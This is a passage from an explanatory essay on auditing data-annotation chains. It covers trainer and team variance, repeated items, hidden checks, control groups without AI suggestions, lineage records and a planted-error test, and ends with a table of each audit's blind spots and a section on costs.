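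- Among trainers, the averages have a variance of 10. Differences between teams would produce 6 / 4, or 1.5, so the trainers account for 8.5.

In this invented example, trainers account for 38% of the total, teams for 18% and individuals for 44%. The calculation assumes everyone labels enough items for random slips to average out. Individuals have the largest share, but retraining six trainers is far cheaper than retraining 120 annotators.

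Survey statisticians have long used this approach. Lyberg describes a US Census Bureau model that separates the ordinary variance of coding from the variance that comes from correlated errors. To estimate the two, an agency repeats some of the coding and assigns work to coders by a planned scheme.

With six trainers, the method gives only a rough estimate of how much trainers differ in general. The variance also doesn't reflect errors that all six share, though these would show up in the average bias relative to the authors' labels.

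### Repeated items and hidden checks

A vendor can also have annotators relabel items they labeled some time ago. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used this kind of audit in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, where two annotators marked which uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers annoyed them. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers, mixed with the remaining work.

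In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had sixteen crowd workers label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then label the same items again two weeks later. On average, workers repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. The researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary ones.

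Abercrombie and colleagues suggest combining the two measures in what they call the reliability-stability matrix:

| | Annotators agree with one another | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers stay the same | Straightforward item, good quality | Subjective item |
| People change their answers | Systematic errors or changing values | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work |

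The matrix would help a vendor decide whether to clarify an item or accept that opinions differ, but a test did not support it. Two language researchers sorted items as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, and these categories had no significant relationship with the two measures. The researchers also struggled to agree with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

In a training chain, annotators who all learned the same misreading and apply it consistently will agree with one another and with their own earlier answers, so their labels fall under "good quality" in the matrix. Repeated items can reveal annotators whose labeling has changed since the first round, but not those who were wrong from the start.

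Inconsistent labeling can also look like real change. An early Swedish study compared people's occupations at different times in a labor survey and found that only 40% of the apparent moves between major occupational groups were real. Coding errors had produced the rest. A client comparing two versions of a chatbot could similarly mistake labeling noise for a change in the chatbot's behavior.

Hidden checks measure how annotators work when they don't know which items are being checked. In the observer experiments of the 1970s, agreement fell when people did not know that anyone was checking. A vendor can test for this by mixing items with known labels into ordinary work and comparing the results with an announced test of equal difficulty. If a team scores 90% on the announced test and 75% on the hidden items, its members know the rule but do not always apply it. If they score 75% on both,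 they may have learned the rule wrong. The hidden items should appear throughout a shift, since the annotators whom Mou and colleagues identified did worse in the second half of a session. The vendor can tell annotators that hidden checks exist without revealing which items they are.

### Work without AI suggestions

When annotators see a model's suggested labels, the vendor needs to know what they would have chosen without them. It can withhold suggestions from a random tenth of items and have the guideline writers label a sample from each group. Suppose the guideline writers flag 20% of items in both samples, while annotators flag 17% without suggestions and 12% with them. The suggestions have moved the labels further from the guideline writers' reading, although annotators probably agree with each other more.

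Withholding the model's suggestions from only some items may underestimate their influence. Annotators who saw suggestions all morning may carry the model's biases over to items without them, as participants did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. Using a separate group of annotators who never see suggestions solves this problem, unless they secretly consult a chatbot.

Several experiments, including one in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, have used such control groups. A commercial project could keep a small, permanent group and replace members who leave.

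### Lineage records

A lineage record logs who or what trained each annotator or grader, and with which guideline version and examples. For a person, it would name the trainer, team lead and reviewers, and list the practice items and any AI suggestions the person saw, with dates. For an AI grader, it would list the base model, the prompt version and the source of its training labels.

The record makes the other audits far more useful, although it cannot reveal an error by itself. When the guideline's authors discover that a reviewer has been dismissing home remedies, the vendor can look up everyone whose work that reviewer corrected and recheck their labels. The vendor can also use the record to check whether two teams are independent enough to compare, and whether a change in labels followed an official revision of the guideline.

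Parts of such a record already exist. After each assessment, NAEP staff update their notes on how scorers handled particular kinds of answers, so that trainers in later years know those decisions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to log the date, prompt version and agreement figures after each round of prompt changes. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* proposes a form with a field for hand-offs between organizations, which would commit both sides to the same categories and level of detail.

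Informal teaching is the hardest to record. A log would not include a remark at someone's desk, and annotators may ask fewer questions if they know each one is recorded. The vendor could log its official chat channels and promise not to use the logs for performance reviews.

### A planted-error test

All of these audits look for errors whose origin nobody knows. In a planted-error test, the vendor deliberately introduces a harmless misreading at one tier of a trial project and follows it down the chain. It could work like this:

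1. The vendor sets up a project whose labels nobody will use, such as sorting recipes by type of dish. Everyone agrees beforehand to join a trial in which some instructions may be wrong, and scores do not affect anyone's pay.
2. The correct guideline counts chilled soups as soup. By lottery, four of eight trainers receive a version that limits soup to hot dishes. They do not know that two versions exist, so they teach it sincerely.
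3. The trainers teach team leads, who teach annotators, some of whom later teach newcomers. Leads and annotators can read the correct guideline, but newcomers learn only from their teachers.
4. Every tier labels the same recipes, which include chilled soups, hot soups and other cold dishes.
5. The vendor runs its usual checks, notes which ones raise an alarm, and then explains the test to everyone.

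Invented results might look like this:

| Tier | Chilled soups rejected, altered guideline | Chilled soups rejected, correct guideline | Difference | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 95% | 5% | 90 points | |
| Team leads | 70% | 7% | 63 points | 0.70 |
| Annotators | 52% | 8% | 44 points | 0.70 |
| Newcomers | 57% | 9% | 48 points | 1.09 |

The last column divides each difference by the one above it. A ratio below 1 means that annotators in that tier corrected part of the error, and one above 1 means that the error grew. Here the error shrank while annotators could read the guideline and grew slightly once they could not. If newcomers in the altered branch also began to reject cold noodle broths, the error would have spread to dishes the altered line didn't mention.

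The vendor can also use the test to evaluate its own checks, because it knows where the error is. If agreement stayed high, reviewers accepted the labels, and the gold items contained only hot soups, all three checks would have missed an error that affected half the chilled soups.

The number of trainers matters more than the number of recipes. With eight trainers, there are 70 ways to choose the four who receive the altered guideline, so the chance that their groups would have the four highest error rates by luck is 1 in 70. With six trainers, three of whom receive it, the chance of the equivalent result is 1 in 20, or 1 in 10 if the vendor would also have counted the three lowest error rates as evidence of an effect.

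Nobody seems to have published such a test on a labeling chain, but each part of it has a precedent. In 1961, the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell had confederates in a small group exaggerate their reports of an optical illusion, then replaced the members one by one with people who didn't know about the plan. The exaggeration persisted for several rounds of replacements after the last confederate left, then faded. *FLAWS* (2025) tests AI reviewers with errors that language models inserted into scientific papers. *FLAWS* had to filter out insertions that were invalid or too easy to find, and a vendor would need to do the same.

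In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into 1,918 records of simulated household tasks, each at a known layer of a system that combined people, an AI agent and automatic controls. They then trained models that identified the layer with a macro-F1 of about 0.70. The researchers had to remove one field from the records because the program that inserted the faults had filled it in, which revealed when each fault began. A labeling vendor that deliberately alters guidelines to test an audit should likewise hide the list of changes from the people who trace the error.

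A planted error may spread differently from a natural one, because people hold weaker opinions about soup than about medicine and because a sentence in an official document has more authority than a trainer's slip. The vendor would have to plant several kinds of misreading to estimate how misreadings usually spread through its training chain.

### What each audit can and cannot detect

| Distortion | Audit | Blind spot | Use so far |
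|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Agreement between annotators | Errors that everyone shares | Common in AI labeling |
| Carelessness or ignorance of clear rules | Gold items | Cases the gold items leave out | Common in AI labeling |
| Visible mistakes in single labels | Review of finished work | Errors the reviewer shares or overlooks | Common in AI labeling |
| A misreading that begins at one tier | Blind relabeling by authors, tier by tier | Omissions the authors share; rare cases | Expert relabeling tried; the version by tier comes from exam research |
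| Change between successive groups | Anchor set | Errors in the authors' labels; topics outside the set | Partly tried; the full method comes from national assessments |
| Habits of particular trainers or teams | Random assignment to trainers | Errors common to all trainers | Borrowed from survey statistics |
| Change within one person | Repeated items | Stable misreadings | Tried in research projects |
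| Lower effort when nobody is checking | Hidden checks compared with announced ones | Misreadings that the answer key shares | Hidden gold items tried; the comparison comes from observer research |
| Influence of a model's labels | Control group without suggestions | Habits learned from the model earlier; secret chatbot use | Tried in experiments |
| Deliberate revisions mistaken for drift | Lineage record | Informal teaching | Partly tried; fuller versions proposed |
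| Growth of an error from tier to tier | Planted-error test | Natural errors that spread differently | Proposed |

### Costs and ways to fail

The audit mainly requires the authors' time. At two minutes per item, three authors would need about 34 hours in total to label 343 answers each. The 1970 US and Swedish censuses reduced the work by using a third coder only on items where the first two disagreed. This would cut the total to 24 hours if two authors disagreed on a tenth of the answers. NCES limits the work by having a second person score only a sample, which its *Mathematics Interrater Agreement* puts at 5% of answers in large assessments and 25% in smaller ones.

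Anchor items lose their value when annotators recognize them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers spot and flag gold questions when a small pool is reused. It also mentions a rule of thumb that each worker should get as many gold questions as the square root of the number of labels they provide, so a worker who provides 900 labels needs about 30. Workers who talk to each other about the questions will identify the gold ones sooner. AI graders can also learn the items if someone includes them in training data. To test for a leak, the guideline authors can label some fresh items of similar difficulty each quarter. If annotators score 92% on the old items and 80% on the fresh ones, the vendor should retire the old set.

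NAEP uses old answers both to qualify new scorers and to monitor them later. A vendor can do this too, but it should use different answers for each purpose, because people remember items they discussed in training.

The guideline's authors may drift as well. When Statistics Sweden asked its expert coders to code the same census forms twice, they often disagreed with themselves, although their codes served as the standard for everyone else. The mix of items can also shift judgment. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some older papers in their second batch because annotators may apply a category more readily when it becomes rare. If a chatbot improves and harmful answers become uncommon, the guideline's authors may start to flag milder ones without noticing. To guard against this, they can relabel part of the anchor set without seeing their earlier labels. If their interpretation of the guideline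 has changed and they prefer the new one, they should revise the guideline, relabel the whole set and record the date.

Some tasks have no single right label, so gold items would make no sense for them. For example, Zamaraeva and colleagues' two annotators each found about one in ten uses of "rather than" in recent papers annoying, but they seldom picked the same ones. The vendor can still compare how often each group uses a label and check whether trained annotators' answers are more alike than those of similar people who only read the guideline. If so, the trainers may have cleared up misunderstandings, or they may have replaced people's views with their own. Someone would have to ask the annotators for their reasons to tell which.
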